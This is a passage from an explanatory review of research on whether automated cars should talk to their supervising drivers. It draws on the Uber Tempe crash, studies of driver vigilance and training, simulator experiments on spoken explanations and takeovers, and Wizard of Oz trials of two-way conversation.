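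An automated car also makes different kinds of mistakes from a learner. Most instructors once made the same errors as their pupils, and they can see a pupil forget to check a mirror. Few people would guess that a car might keep reclassifying a pedestrian, as Uber's did. Templeton notes that robots are more diligent and predictable than people, and that their senses are better than ours in some respects and worse in others. Templeton suggests playing a sound whenever the system ignores a sensor reading it classifies as false. A driver could learn one system's typical errors this way, until a software update changed them.

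A learner also improves within the hour, which rewards the instructor for speaking up, but a car's driving software normally stays the same throughout a trip. Templeton points out that the robot has the advantage in the long run, since a lesson from one car can improve the whole fleet, whereas each teenager has to be taught separately. That could motivate a safety operator, whose employer wants the corrections, but it offers less to a supervising driver who has had to repeat the same correction at the same roundabout every morning for a month.

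Instructors are trained and paid, and a car's owner is usually neither. But Uber's operator was both, so closing this gap would not be enough. How long the work lasts may matter more. In Leesman's interview *A brain as good as ours*, Stanton uses driving instructors as a warning. They must watch the learner, the road and everyone else on it while deciding whether to intervene, which he calls far more demanding than driving. He estimates that people can keep up this constant vigilance for roughly 20 minutes before it drains them, whereas Uber's operators worked eight-hour shifts.

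Stanton, the researcher who did most to promote the talking co-pilot, also thinks the instructor's job is a bad one to give to drivers. These views are compatible because Stanton wants the car to support a driver who still does some of the driving. But they conflict with any plan to make people full-time instructors of their own cars. In *Driving Automation and Autonomy*, Stanton calls the present arrangement "the worst of all worlds", since the driver must monitor the car and isn't free to do anything else. A conversation might make the monitoring more bearable, but the driver still wouldn't be free to do other things.

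### When the human is the pupil

Making the vehicle the instructor avoids one of these problems, because the driver does improve. The vehicle could start by teaching a single function on a quiet road and say less as the driver learned. Drivers who tire of constant commentary might put up with a few weeks of lessons.

There is evidence that the back-up driver's role can be taught. The RAC Foundation's *Driver training for future automated vehicles* (2020) reports a University of Nottingham study in which some drivers received behavioural training and others only an operating manual. When the vehicle told them to take over, the trained drivers first looked at the road after 7.3 seconds on average, compared with 21 seconds for the others. They kept glancing at their phones or other tasks for 1.8 seconds, compared with 11.2 for the others. However, the training came before the drive and not from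 the car.

A car may also be able to teach. *Effects of Multimodal Explanations for Autonomous Driving on Driving Performance, Cognitive Load* (2024) proposes that people could improve their driving by watching an AI coach, and studies this using performance driving, the fast driving done on a racetrack. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), a thesis, concludes from a before-and-after study that watching such a coach is a promising way to teach novices, but warns against overwhelming them with complex information.

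However, a racing coach teaches what it does well, while a supervising driver needs to learn what the car does badly. The car also cannot demonstrate supervision the way an instructor can take the wheel and demonstrate a turn. It can teach the limits its engineers know about, such as a blocked view or faded lane markings. It can prepare the driver for failures nobody has found yet only by teaching the habit of checking the road, and the driver has to keep up that habit after the lessons stop, through long stretches in which nothing goes wrong.

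## The case for other safeguards than explanation

A vehicle that explains its intentions, or even teaches its back-up driver, still leaves that driver with a job that is dull nearly all the time. Critics who doubt that explanation can fix this disagree about what would. Some want to abolish the job because they think people cannot do it, however much they know. Others would secure the driver's attention directly, fit brakes that work without it, or train drivers before they set off. Some of these positions conflict. If people can't supervise reliable automation, for example, training them to do it is as futile as explaining things to them.

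### Abolishing the back-up driver

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported experiments modelled on the work of wartime radar operators, who watched a screen for enemy targets. His subjects had clear instructions and wanted to succeed, but they detected less the longer they watched. Thousands of reports on the problem have followed, according to Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, a literature survey led from Delft University of Technology. They add that many of the classic experiments used young, highly trained and motivated operators, so there is little reason to expect better of ordinary drivers.

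Mackworth's watchers knew what they were looking for, and the Tempe operator knew her system, so ignorance did not cause their lapses of attention. This is a serious problem for explanation, because if attention fails in people who already understand the task, giving them more information does not address the cause.

Better engineering doesn't help either, since people watch a reliable system less well.

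In 2018, after studying video of people using Tesla's Autopilot on real roads, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues came to doubt that drivers should be given a supervising role. The drivers in the videos showed signs of complacency and too much trust. The researchers suggested that people in the car are protected only if they drive with at most the steering or the speed automated, or don't drive at all. Two of the researchers, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, had earlier proposed the chatty co-driver. Ford and Waymo have each at some point chosen to skip the levels of automation that need constant supervision.

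A car with no back-up driver needs another way to handle trouble, and the usual proposal is that it should stop by itself. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in the magazine Communications of the ACM that if a person needs a minute to re-engage with the driving and the car needs ten seconds to pull over and stop, the car should stop. That may hold up traffic, but Koopman thinks it is much safer than handing control to someone who doesn't know what is going on.

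Koopman also identifies the proposal's main weakness, which is that a car can stop for a problem only if it detects that it has one. He says that building a car that can detect its own confusion is almost as hard as building one that can cope. Uber's software repeatedly reclassified Herzberg while the car continued at about 45 mph. Abolition also does little for safety operators, because someone has to watch the first vehicles on public roads even if a developer does more of its testing in simulation or on closed tracks.

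Removing the back-up driver is a direct alternative to explanation, since nobody then needs to be ready to take over. A car can combine an automatic stop with explanation. For example, a Level 3 car can explain why the driver needs to resume control and then pull over if the driver doesn't respond.

Another, milder version gives people less supervising to do. Cabrall and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy in which operators monitored automation better after it had temporarily handed control back to them. Scallen, Hancock and Duley switched participants between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and found that participants performed better on the shorter cycles but had to work harder. A car could announce each change of control, so this approach combines easily with explanation.

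### Securing attention directly

The argument for cameras is that a car can check whether drivers are looking at the road, rather than rely on explanations to make them look. The Tempe crash supports this well. Uber's camera recorded the operator's longest look down, but nothing in the car reacted. An alarm connected to that camera could have alerted her a whole lap of the route before Herzberg stepped into the road.

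Carmakers were slow to use cameras this way. When Cabrall and colleagues compared Level 2 systems from seven manufacturers in about 2017, only Cadillac's watched the driver's face. Most judged attention from the steering, which shows whether a hand is on the wheel but not where the driver is looking. Tesla's system first displayed a message telling the driver to hold the wheel. It beeped about 15 seconds later and began to slow the car after about 30 seconds, in which time a car at 70 mph travels more than 900 metres.

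After the Tempe crash, the NTSB wanted federal regulators to check companies' test plans for safeguards, including adequate monitoring of the driver's engagement, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*.

A camera can detect where drivers are looking but not whether they are thinking about the road, and on a test track some drivers who were watching the road still failed to act. A camera's usefulness also depends on what the car does when the driver looks away. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers controlled the car better when it handed back control on a fixed schedule than when it did so because they had been looking away. An alarm or a spoken prompt may therefore be better than suddenly handing control to someone who isn't looking. Cameras and explanations can complement each other, because the car can use the camera to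 decide when to give a message and to check whether it worked.

Stanton and colleagues put more weight on the way companies organise the work. Their recommendations from the Tempe crash run from international standards down to the contents of the glovebox. For the test vehicle itself, they propose that:

- two operators divide the work, so that one always watches the road while the other deals with the screen, and swap regularly to get enough rest
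- both have controls, so that either can drive
- the car's own safety systems stay on, including automatic emergency braking
- phones go in the glovebox before the car moves.

They also want the company to analyse the operator's tasks and workload, and to run pilot studies with human drivers to find problems early. They come closest to asking for more information from the car when they suggest a standard for head-up displays.

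Each of the four measures would have changed something specific that night. A second operator could have handled the tablet and would have noticed the television show. The glovebox rule is stricter than Uber's ban on using phones, and a colleague can see at a glance whether someone has broken it. A second operator means paying another wage, and the two people may start to rely on each other. Private cars can't use this remedy.

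A second operator can also provide explanations. The operator watching the screen can tell the driver "It's lost the cyclist," much as the second officer in the fuel-leak case mentioned a gauge that looked wrong. In a test fleet, a colleague may therefore be an alternative to a synthetic voice, with the advantage of being able to notice when the driver has stopped listening.

The Tempe crash gives little reason to expect much from shorter shifts, though they look like an easy improvement on Uber's eight hours and can be combined with any other safeguard. The car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes when it hit Herzberg, just inside the 20 minutes for which Stanton thinks people can keep up constant vigilance. The operator's longest look away came even earlier. Shorter shifts would reduce fatigue, but fatigue was not a factor in this crash.

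Unlike the other measures, emergency braking works even when the back-up driver has stopped paying attention. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own system. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times, and the car avoided it in 17 of them, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*. Volvo was testing its own system, and the tests cover only one collision. Still, there is no comparable evidence that explanations would have saved Herzberg. Uber made the Volvo system available again after the crash, and the NTSB judged that this reduced the risk of testing. A car can have both safeguards, but a developer with time to install only one should choose emergency braking.

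### Training before the drive

Training can be given at length in a quiet room, whereas a driver has to take in a message from a moving car while watching the traffic. The University of Nottingham study published by the RAC Foundation tested a 15-minute course on a routine called CHAT, short for "check, assess, take over". Drivers learned to check themselves, the mirrors and the blind spot, then to assess the situation and their next step, and only then to take the controls. A narrated slide show covered the reasons for the routine and an example of its use. A comparison group spent 15 minutes reading a manual adapted from Tesla's.

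All of them then used a simulated Level 3 car. It drove itself along a dual carriageway for about ten minutes while they did whatever they liked, mostly on phones, tablets and laptops. Then it gave them 60 seconds to prepare to drive. During that minute another car followed closely behind, plainly visible in the mirrors.

| Average per driver, unless stated | CHAT course (11 drivers) | Manual (13 drivers) |
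|---|---|---|
| Time from the notice to the first look at the road or mirrors | 7.3 seconds | 21.3 seconds |
| Further time until the last look at the other task | 1.8 seconds | 11.2 seconds |
| Mirror checks while the car drove itself | 37.8 | 15.8 |
| Mirror checks between the notice and manual driving | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Drivers who saw the car behind | 10 of 11 | 3 of 13 |

These differences are large for 15 minutes of teaching. They also matter for Koopman's comparison. Drivers who had read the manual took more than 32 seconds on average to put their other task aside for good, and his car would have stopped at the roadside long before then. CHAT drivers took about nine seconds, roughly as long as the stop itself.

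But the study has weaknesses. Five of the CHAT drivers weren't doing another task when the notice came, compared with three of the others, which may explain part of the gap in glance times, though the training may be why they weren't. More importantly, the researchers measured the habits they had taught a few minutes earlier. The University of Nottingham's *Driver training essential to meet demands of automated vehicles of the future* (2020) says that the training probably motivated drivers to behave in a particular way, and that a checklist is not enough on its own. The two groups also drove equally well after taking over, by measures such as how steadily they kept their lane.

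Nobody yet knows whether the habit lasts. In an earlier study by the same group, people who commuted in a simulated Level 3 car for a week stayed absorbed in their other tasks for longer each day. In the CHAT study, trust had already risen after a single uneventful drive among the drivers who read the manual, but not among those who took the course. That is encouraging, though one drive is a weak test of whether the habit will last.

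In *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave drivers much less time, with six or ten seconds' notice to take over. They divided 48 novices into three groups. The first learned only how to operate the system, the second also learned about its limits and the driver's responsibilities, and the third learned all of this and practised taking over. The second and third groups reacted about 0.8 seconds faster than the first. Practice made no further difference to reaction time, but the drivers who had practised looked more at the mirrors and roadsides.

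The benefit in seconds is far smaller than in the CHAT study, probably because drivers can't delay for 20 seconds when they have only ten. CHAT mainly changed what people did when they had time to spare. Still, a car at 70 mph travels 25 metres in just 0.8 seconds.

Wang and colleagues cite several studies in which knowing a system's limits wasn't enough to prepare people for takeovers. In one, by DeGuzman and Donmez, drivers took over faster after training that stressed their responsibility than after training about the system's limitations. A car that explains what it can't see is also telling its driver about limitations, so explanation alone may not prepare the driver to take over.

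Training can still be combined with explanation, and the Nottingham researchers think the best solution would use both training and the design of the car. A course can teach a full routine, which a car can't easily do in ten seconds, but the course can't warn a driver about the van at the next junction. The researchers chose the name CHAT partly to suggest a conversation between partners, and the car could prompt the routine when it asks the driver to take over.

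### Where explanation sits among the remedies

Cabrall and colleagues sorted the ways of keeping people engaged into six areas. Three raters read 34 publications on supervising automation and judged which area best matched each one's conclusions. An area received one point each time a rater ranked it first and half a point each time a rater ranked it second. The last column of the table applies the areas to a talking car.

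| Area | Example | Points | Relation to explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the supervising role | Skip Level 2 | 3 | Competes |
| Reduce the role | Return control to the driver at set times | 33.5 | Combines |
| Change how the role feels | Let people feel they are driving while automation backs them up | 5.5 | Can conflict |
| Train, select or reward people | CHAT | 23.5 | Combines |
| Support people's thinking and mental models | Report the system's state and limits | 34 | Includes it |
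| Use the task and surroundings | Show how the gap to the car ahead is changing | 32 | Includes messages about the road |

Explanation therefore belongs to the highest-scoring area and overlaps with another that scored almost as well. But the points measure what researchers recommend rather than what works. The raters' agreement was only fair, and all three made the same first choice for only six publications. Only two of the 34 publications were about cars. A search for ways to keep people attentive is also unlikely to find authors who would rather people not supervise at all, so the score of 3 is weak evidence about the case for abolishing supervision.

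The conflict in the third row comes from a proposal by Norman, who also made the early case for feedback. In 2007 he suggested that a car could control itself precisely while feeling loose and wobbly to the driver, who would then take more care. If the car truthfully announced "Steering is fully under control", the driver would have less reason to take care.

### Ten words at 43 mph

The most concrete objection to having the car speak is that speech is slow. At 150 words a minute, a ten-word warning such as "There is someone crossing ahead, so please take over now" takes four seconds, during which a car at 43 mph travels about 77 metres. Saying "Brake!" takes 0.4 seconds, during which the car travels about 8 metres, and a beep can be even quicker. Drivers then need time to react, although some will start reacting before the sentence ends.

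In Tempe, the car could have warned its operator no earlier than 5.6 seconds before impact, when its sensors first detected Herzberg. Saying "Something in the road, can't tell what" would have taken half that time, leaving 2.8 seconds, slightly less than the operator had needed for her routine takeover. She might have looked up at the first word and braked in time. But to give that warning reliably, the car would have to speak whenever it detected something it couldn't classify, and drivers would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

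Advocates can reply that narration is meant to keep the driver attentive before an emergency, not to announce one. A driver who has been following the car's account of the road should already be looking when something goes wrong, and would not need to be told. The potential gain is large. When police re-enacted the crash at night, the driver could see an officer standing with a bicycle from at least 194 metres away, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. At 45 mph, a car takes nearly ten seconds to cover that distance. That figure is generous because the driver knew where to look and the officer was standing at the point of impact, but even the NTSB's two to four seconds would probably have been enough.

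The sequence of events in Tempe partly supports the reply. Transport Topics reported that the operator's last look down began six seconds before the impact. That was just before the sensors detected anyone, so a message about Herzberg would have come too late to prevent the look, and only something earlier in the trip could have. But the operator had looked down about once every eight seconds for the previous three minutes, with a television show playing. Narration would have had to be more interesting than the show, or at least frequent enough to keep interrupting it, and one message a minute comes to 480 in an eight-hour shift.

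If narration works by preventing lapses in attention, it can't replace emergency braking or a short, sharp alarm for the lapses that still happen. An experiment that plays a message just before a takeover can't show that narration prevents lapses. That would take long, uneventful drives in which researchers record where people look before anything goes wrong.

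## Do spoken explanations improve drivers' understanding and takeovers?

In experiments, explanations usually help people say what is happening around an automated car, and they tend to raise trust if they come before the car acts. There is much less evidence that they help people take over. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026), a simulator study of 64 people, compared a basic interface in a Level 3 car with one that gave explanations. The explanations did not significantly shorten takeover times.

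Researchers have measured trust, comfort, situation awareness and takeover quality. It is easy to mistake a gain in one for a gain in another, but a driver could improve on the first three and still crash. Trust is how far people believe the car will do its job. Comfort is how the drive feels, including anxiety, annoyance and time pressure. Situation awareness is the driver's knowledge of the situation. Researchers test it by stopping a simulation to ask questions, or by asking drivers to rate their own awareness. Takeover quality covers how soon the driver steers or brakes, whether they avoid the crash and how well they then control the car.

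### Better steering, worse feelings

An early experiment at Stanford University shows how far these outcomes can diverge. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) put 64 students aged 18 to 27 in a driving simulator built from half a Ford Mustang. The students drove a 12-kilometre course for about half an hour. They steered and used the pedals as usual, but the car braked by itself when debris or a pedestrian suddenly appeared.

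About a second before the car braked, one group heard what the researchers call a "how" message, which names the action: "Car is braking". Another group heard a "why" message, which gives the reason: "Obstacle ahead". A third heard both combined, "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and the fourth heard nothing.

Students who heard the combined message ran over the edge of the road 1.06 times on average, compared with 2.81 times for those who heard only that the car was braking. But they also felt worst, by their own reports of anxiety, annoyance and frustration, while those who heard only the reason felt best. Giving a reason also raised students' ratings of the car for qualities such as intelligence and reliability (24.3 against 21.4 on the study's index).

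Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" encouraged students to leave everything to the car, even the steering, and that the combined message gave them too much to process. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. The length of the messages may also have mattered. At an ordinary speaking rate, the combined message takes 2.8 seconds and would have continued well after the braking began, whereas "Obstacle ahead" takes 0.8 seconds and would have finished in time.

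The safety result applies only to steering. The researchers also recorded collisions, speeding, missed stop signs, traffic-light violations and driving time, and found no significant differences in any of them. If the six measures are independent, a difference this strong would appear in at least one of them by chance about one time in sixteen. Giving the reason alone made no difference to steering compared with silence. The students were also steering throughout, so the experiment shows how messages affect someone who is already driving rather than a back-up driver.

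### Trust depends on when the car speaks

*Look who's talking now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) directly tested the timing of explanations. The 32 participants, aged 27 on average, each took four drives of six to eight minutes in a simulated Level 4 car. On every drive the car did three unexpected things, such as changing its route or stopping for a police vehicle. It explained them seven seconds beforehand on one drive and within a second afterwards on another. On a third it asked permission first ("Unclear lane lines, reroute?"), and on the remaining one it said nothing.

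People trusted the car most when it explained its actions beforehand. Explaining them afterwards earned no more trust than saying nothing. Letting people approve the car's actions did not raise trust ratings either, and people thought the car was less intelligent when it asked for approval than when it announced what it would do. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the four drives.

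The result for asking permission depends on the measure of trust. When participants ranked the four drives by trust, instead of rating each on a questionnaire, they ranked asking permission about as high as explaining beforehand, and both above the other two. Du and colleagues suggest that participants may have meant something different by trust than the questionnaire measured.

Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, compares the car to a friend who is running late. He says in Newman's account of the study, *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?*, that an apology afterwards may limit the loss of trust, but a call beforehand can even increase it. Two earlier experiments that Du and colleagues review fit this pattern. Forster and colleagues found in 2017 that people trusted a car more when it announced its actions aloud. Körber and colleagues found in 2018 that explaining a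 takeover request afterwards did not raise trust, although people felt they understood the system better.

The four drives in the 2019 experiment contained different events, which may account for some of the difference in trust. On the silent drive, for example, a vehicle ahead swerved, while on the drive with advance explanations an oversized vehicle blocked the road. Participants were also told not to take over, so the study measured the trust of passengers.

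### Do people know more about the road?

The clearest gain in knowledge comes from a study that used videos instead of a car or simulator. In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022) recruited 340 licensed drivers online and showed them six short videos of an automated car behaving in puzzling ways. In one, the car stops abruptly, and some seconds later a pedestrian crosses from behind a bus.

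The explanations came in three lengths. The shortest gave only what the car had detected ("Running pedestrian detected"). The next added what this meant ("Pedestrian has an intention to cross the street"), and the longest also included a forecast ("90% risk of hitting a pedestrian"). Some viewers saw only text, others saw text and heard a synthetic voice, and a control group got no explanation. Each video paused halfway for three questions about what was there, what it meant and what would need attention next.

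Viewers who received any explanation scored much higher than those who received none, and the explanations accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. Scores did not differ significantly between the three explanation lengths. Adding the voice raised scores slightly, but accounted for less than one percent of the variation.

This is good evidence that people take in what a car tells them, but weaker evidence that they notice more of what is on the road. One practice question asked which road user was in front of the car, and a viewer could answer such a question by remembering the message. The viewers also had no other task to distract them.

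Viewers trusted the car more when the explanation included the meaning but no forecast than when it was shorter or longer, though they found this version more work than the shortest one. When the explanations were text only, viewers were less satisfied with the longest one than with the other two. Adding a voice made the longest one more satisfying, perhaps because people can take in more when they both read and hear an explanation.

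Knowledge is more useful if people can apply it once the explanations stop. *Effects of Multimodal Explanations for Autonomous Driving on Driving Performance, Cognitive Load* tested this with 41 licensed drivers who were new to racing. They sat in a moving simulator while an AI drove four laps of a Californian racetrack, then drove it themselves. One group watched without any explanation. The other three received about eight minutes of instruction, in different forms:

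- a voice saying where to place the car ("what")
- a voice giving both the position and the reason for it ("what" and "why")
- a line projected on the track to show the position, with a voice giving the reason.

Compared with the group that only watched, drivers who heard just the positions moved about 0.3 metres closer to the ideal line, but their top speed improved by 9 mph less, possibly because they were concentrating on position. Drivers who saw the line and heard the reasons also moved about 0.3 metres closer, without a significant loss of speed. Those who heard both positions and reasons showed no significant gain over the group that only watched, and many found the amount of speech overwhelming.

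This seems to conflict with Stanford's finding that drivers steered best when the message gave both the action and the reason. But the Stanford message was seven words long, while the racing coach talked for minutes about a difficult new skill. Trust in the coach rose in all four groups, with no significant difference between them, so people may come to trust a car simply by watching it drive well.

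### What happens at the takeover

At a takeover, an explanation competes for time with the thing it is explaining. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, asked 23 people in their twenties to play a number puzzle on a tablet while a simulated car drove towards roadworks. Near the roadworks, another vehicle behaved dangerously. A beep 15 seconds before the roadworks was the takeover request, so the participants were fallback-ready users. Each of them experienced four versions:

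- the beep alone
- a spoken warning, 15 seconds before the beep, that a request was coming
- the beep followed at once by a spoken reason
- the spoken reason first, in time for the beep 15 seconds before the roadworks.

Thirteen people ranked the early warning with a reason first, and 16 ranked the beep alone last. The average rank was 1.70 for the early warning with a reason and 1.87 for the early warning without one. This difference was not significant, so people probably valued the extra time rather than the reason.

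Adding the reason may even have reduced the benefit of the early warning. On a 20-point scale, people rated the time pressure at 6.6 with the beep alone, 2.5 with the plain early warning, and 5.4 with the early warning that included a reason. Eight people said that this last version took too long or told them too much. Trust did not differ significantly between the four versions.

Giving the reason after the beep worked badly for some people. One example, in English translation, is 35 words long. It describes a red car's lane changes, then suggests the driver may be ill or drunk. Saying it aloud takes about 14 seconds, almost all the time available. One participant understood the beep but then "forgot because the explanation distracted me". The study did not report how quickly or how well people took over, so we can't tell whether the versions they liked were safer.

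In a silent failure, the system misses a hazard and carries on, so the supervising driver gets no takeover request. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers through six such failures in a simulator. In one, a pedestrian stepped into the road from behind an advertising board.

The explanations were graphics overlaid on the road instead of speech. One group saw coloured boxes around everything the car had detected, another saw the car's planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. When the car missed a pedestrian, the driver could notice that the box was missing or that the path ran straight through the person.

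The boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness by 0.6 points (the average rating was 5.2). The planned path raised trust by 15.5 points, and the combination raised it by 20.8 (the average was 45.7). Drivers took over in time in about 85 percent of cases, and the displays had no significant direct effect on this. Darkness and hidden hazards mattered much more. At night, drivers had about 0.6 seconds less to spare.

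Wang and colleagues argue that the displays can still help indirectly, because drivers who felt more aware were more likely to take over successfully. That may be right, but the drivers rated their awareness after each event, and having just avoided a pedestrian could itself have made them feel more aware. The study was also small. The researchers calculated that it had only a 43 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the displays, so it could have missed a real benefit.

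The trust result is more worrying. Drivers who could see the car's planned path trusted it more than those who couldn't, even though both groups rated their trust after events in which the car had failed. Perhaps they valued being able to see the car's mistakes. But if they trusted its driving more, the display raised their trust when it should have lowered it.

*With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) found that, in city driving, drivers chose to switch the automation off less often when the car shared its awareness of the situation, and their takeover responses were no slower. Switching it off less often is an improvement only if drivers had been doing so needlessly.

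In some experiments, explanations and other cues improved takeovers. Wiehr and colleagues cite one in which drivers who received an early explanation of the right manoeuvre, in sound and pictures, responded faster and had more time before a collision. In another, an early sound led drivers to look at the road more and put their other task aside sooner. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that projecting the planned path on the windscreen improved responses to silent failures, but their own experiment did not clearly confirm this.

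These more successful messages mostly tell the driver to get ready, or show what is about to happen or what to do. A reason for the car's behaviour may help people understand it without making them any quicker to act.

### Which study changed what

The table covers the six experiments described in most detail above. "No change" means no statistically significant change.

| Study | Person's role | Trust | Comfort | Knowledge of the situation | Takeover quality |
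|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues | Driver with automatic emergency braking | Better opinion of the car with a reason | Worst with action and reason together | Not measured | No takeovers; steering best with action and reason together |
| Du and colleagues | Passenger | Higher with an explanation beforehand | No change in anxiety | Not measured | No takeovers |
| Wiehr and colleagues | Fallback-ready user | No change | Most time pressure with the beep alone | Not measured | Not reported |
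| Avetisyan and colleagues | Viewer of videos | Highest with meaning but no forecast | More mental work with that version | Higher with any explanation | No takeovers |
| *Effects of Multimodal Explanations for Autonomous Driving on Driving Performance, Cognitive Load* | Pupil on a racetrack | Rose equally with and without explanations | Spoken positions and reasons felt overwhelming | No change in a quiz on the ideal line | No takeovers |
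| Wang and colleagues | Supervising driver | Higher with the planned path | No change in how safe drivers felt | Higher with boxes around detected objects | No direct change in success |

Four of the six experiments had no takeovers, and a fifth did not report the quality of its takeovers. It is therefore risky to cite the older studies as evidence that explanation makes back-up drivers safer. For example, Avetisyan and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment on takeovers in which announcing the car's next action made the system seem easier to use and more useful. They say this could lead to better takeovers, but people's opinions of a system don't show how they will perform in an emergency.

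### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ partly because "explanation" covers very different messages. "Obstacle ahead" and "Car is braking" both count, but only the first tells a driver where to look. Combining useful messages doesn't always help. In the study of silent failures, drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness higher than those who saw both the boxes and the path. The kind of failure may also matter. Li, Gao and colleagues, in *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, studied deliberate attempts to fool a Level 3 car. Their preliminary results suggest that explanations helped more against some attacks than others.

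Timing can reverse the effect of the same explanation. Drivers liked hearing it 30 seconds before the roadworks, but hearing it 15 seconds before hindered them.

*Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how long people need to weigh a spoken suggestion. The researchers first asked 315 people how good or bad it would be to follow or ignore a car's advice about routes, overtaking and collisions. They then scored drivers' choices in two experiments, each with 54 people. A choice's score was the average of its value if the car was right and its value if the car was wrong, weighted by the chance of each.

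Drivers came close to the best possible score when they had more than 3.5 seconds to decide. With less time, they tended to make a simple, cautious choice, such as avoiding a collision whatever the car suggested. That may be sensible, but it means a late suggestion has little influence on what the driver does. The 3.5-second threshold may not apply to other situations, and it doesn't include the time needed to put down a phone and look up.

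The results also depend on what else the driver is doing. The online viewers had only a video to watch, while the people approaching the roadworks were busy with a puzzle. Wiehr and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 129 studies in which people took over more slowly if they had been using a tablet or something similar, and faster if the situation was urgent. There seems to be no comparable meta-analysis of explanations and takeovers. *When2Talk* (2026), which reviews research on how people judge explanations from automated cars, lists perceived risk, timing, culture, correctness and the difficulty of the driving among the influences on those judgments. Two experiments can easily differ on several of these at once.

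Most of the drives were also short and eventful. In the 2019 experiment on timing, something unexpected happened every minute or two. Even the drivers facing silent failures had six of them in one session, after a practice failure. People who expect trouble every few minutes have a reason to listen. None of these six experiments lasted long enough to show whether people still listen after dozens of trips over the same route, as Uber's operator in Tempe had made.

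The participants' role may be the biggest difference. A passenger who hears "Emergency vehicle approaching. Stopping" can relax, because the car is dealing with it. A supervising driver who hears the same words has to check that the car is stopping. An explanation that makes people comfortable enough to stop checking would therefore work well for passengers but not for supervising drivers. Of the six experiments in the table, only the one on silent failures tested supervising drivers, and its car did not speak.

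## What happened when drivers and vehicles talked to each other

In nearly all the experiments above, only the car spoke. Researchers have run fewer trials of two-way speech, mostly with small groups. In these trials, people readily corrected the car aloud and asked it questions, but many disliked having to answer its questions. Each trial tested only part of a driving lesson.

Several of these studies are Wizard of Oz experiments, in which hidden people play the part of the machine. The driver talks to a car that seems to understand speech, while someone out of sight listens and types its replies. This lets researchers study such conversations before the software exists.

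### Correcting a car that drives badly

Two Stanford University studies come closest to the version of the lesson in which the vehicle is the learner. *Understanding Driver-Automated Vehicle Interactions Through Wizard of Oz Design Improvisation* (Mok, Sirkin and colleagues, 2015) describes twelve sessions with professional designers in a simulator, a Toyota Avalon facing a wrap-around screen. One hidden operator typed the car's words, and another drove whenever the car was in automated mode. The second operator sometimes drove badly on purpose, drifting sideways or getting too close to something ahead.

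The participants behaved rather like driving instructors. All of them at some point turned the wheel or pressed a pedal without asking for control back, because they wanted to correct the car and let it keep driving. Some also corrected it aloud, with remarks such as "You are drifting to the right". Mok and colleagues thought speech made the driver's intention clearer. A hand on the wheel can mean that the driver wants to steer, wants to feel what the car is doing or is nervous.

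Participants accepted a refusal if the reason was technical, such as when the car could not play music because it had no access to the files. They argued when it refused to break a 35 mph speed limit, and several switched off the automation and drove much faster themselves. A car that takes spoken instructions will have to refuse some, and a driver who dislikes the refusal can take over the driving.

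Most replies took up to ten seconds because the operator had to type them. Participants said this delay was acceptable, but complex answers left an awkward silence in which they wondered whether the car had understood. An immediate "Let me find out" helped. It didn't help when someone asked about a building and got the answer too late, because a car at 30 mph covers about 134 metres in ten seconds.

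Speech was also poor at marking the moment when control passed between driver and car. After the car said "I have control now", people still asked whether they could let go of the wheel. A sentence takes a second or two to say, so it doesn't mark an exact moment. Adding a short chime made the change much clearer.

### Remarks nobody wanted

The other Stanford study, *Eliciting Conversation in Robot Vehicle Interactions* (2016), looked closely at how people answered. Sirkin, Fischer and colleagues put six people through a half-hour simulated drive to an airport, again with one hidden operator talking and another driving. The six had backgrounds in fields such as improvised theatre, playwriting and design, and the researchers told them little more than to interact with the car.

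The car made mistakes, including driving off the road. People gasped, covered their eyes or hit the brakes, so they seem to have taken the simulation seriously. At one point the car asked one driver, "Is my driving better now?" The driver was silent for four seconds, said "um", and answered, "Not yet."

The researchers read that pause as discomfort. In ordinary conversation, people usually give a welcome reply within about 0.3 seconds but delay and hedge an unwelcome one. Sirkin and colleagues treat a silence of more than a second as a sign of serious trouble. Asking for feedback is awkward between people too, because an honest answer may hurt. But drivers may also pause to watch the road or think about the question, and this car took several seconds to reply, which could have slowed the whole conversation.

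By the same test, drivers welcomed practical requests and offers, responding promptly when the car told them to fasten their seat belts or offered them music. They did not welcome personal questions or remarks about the surroundings. When the car mentioned that it had a soft tyre and asked whether the driver had anything to reveal, the driver said "No" after two seconds. One driver replied sarcastically, "I didn't notice," when told that traffic was very heavy.

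Yet Sirkin and colleagues think that these unwelcome remarks raised trust. Drivers first treated the car as a talking navigation system. A remark about a pedestrian didn't fit that mental model, so they revised the model and credited the car with better perception. When the car asked one driver what it had done to earn their trust, the driver mentioned the lack of accidents and then the moment when it "saw that person behind a tree". Others said in interviews that the car had noticed vulnerable people before they had. Participants in the 2015 sessions also found it reassuring when the car mentioned pedestrians.

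The drivers also became more talkative. Driving and control accounted for 60 percent of the first ten things each of them brought up and 24 percent of the last ten. Another 40 percent of the last ten were what the researchers call interpersonal, such as asking what the car could see.

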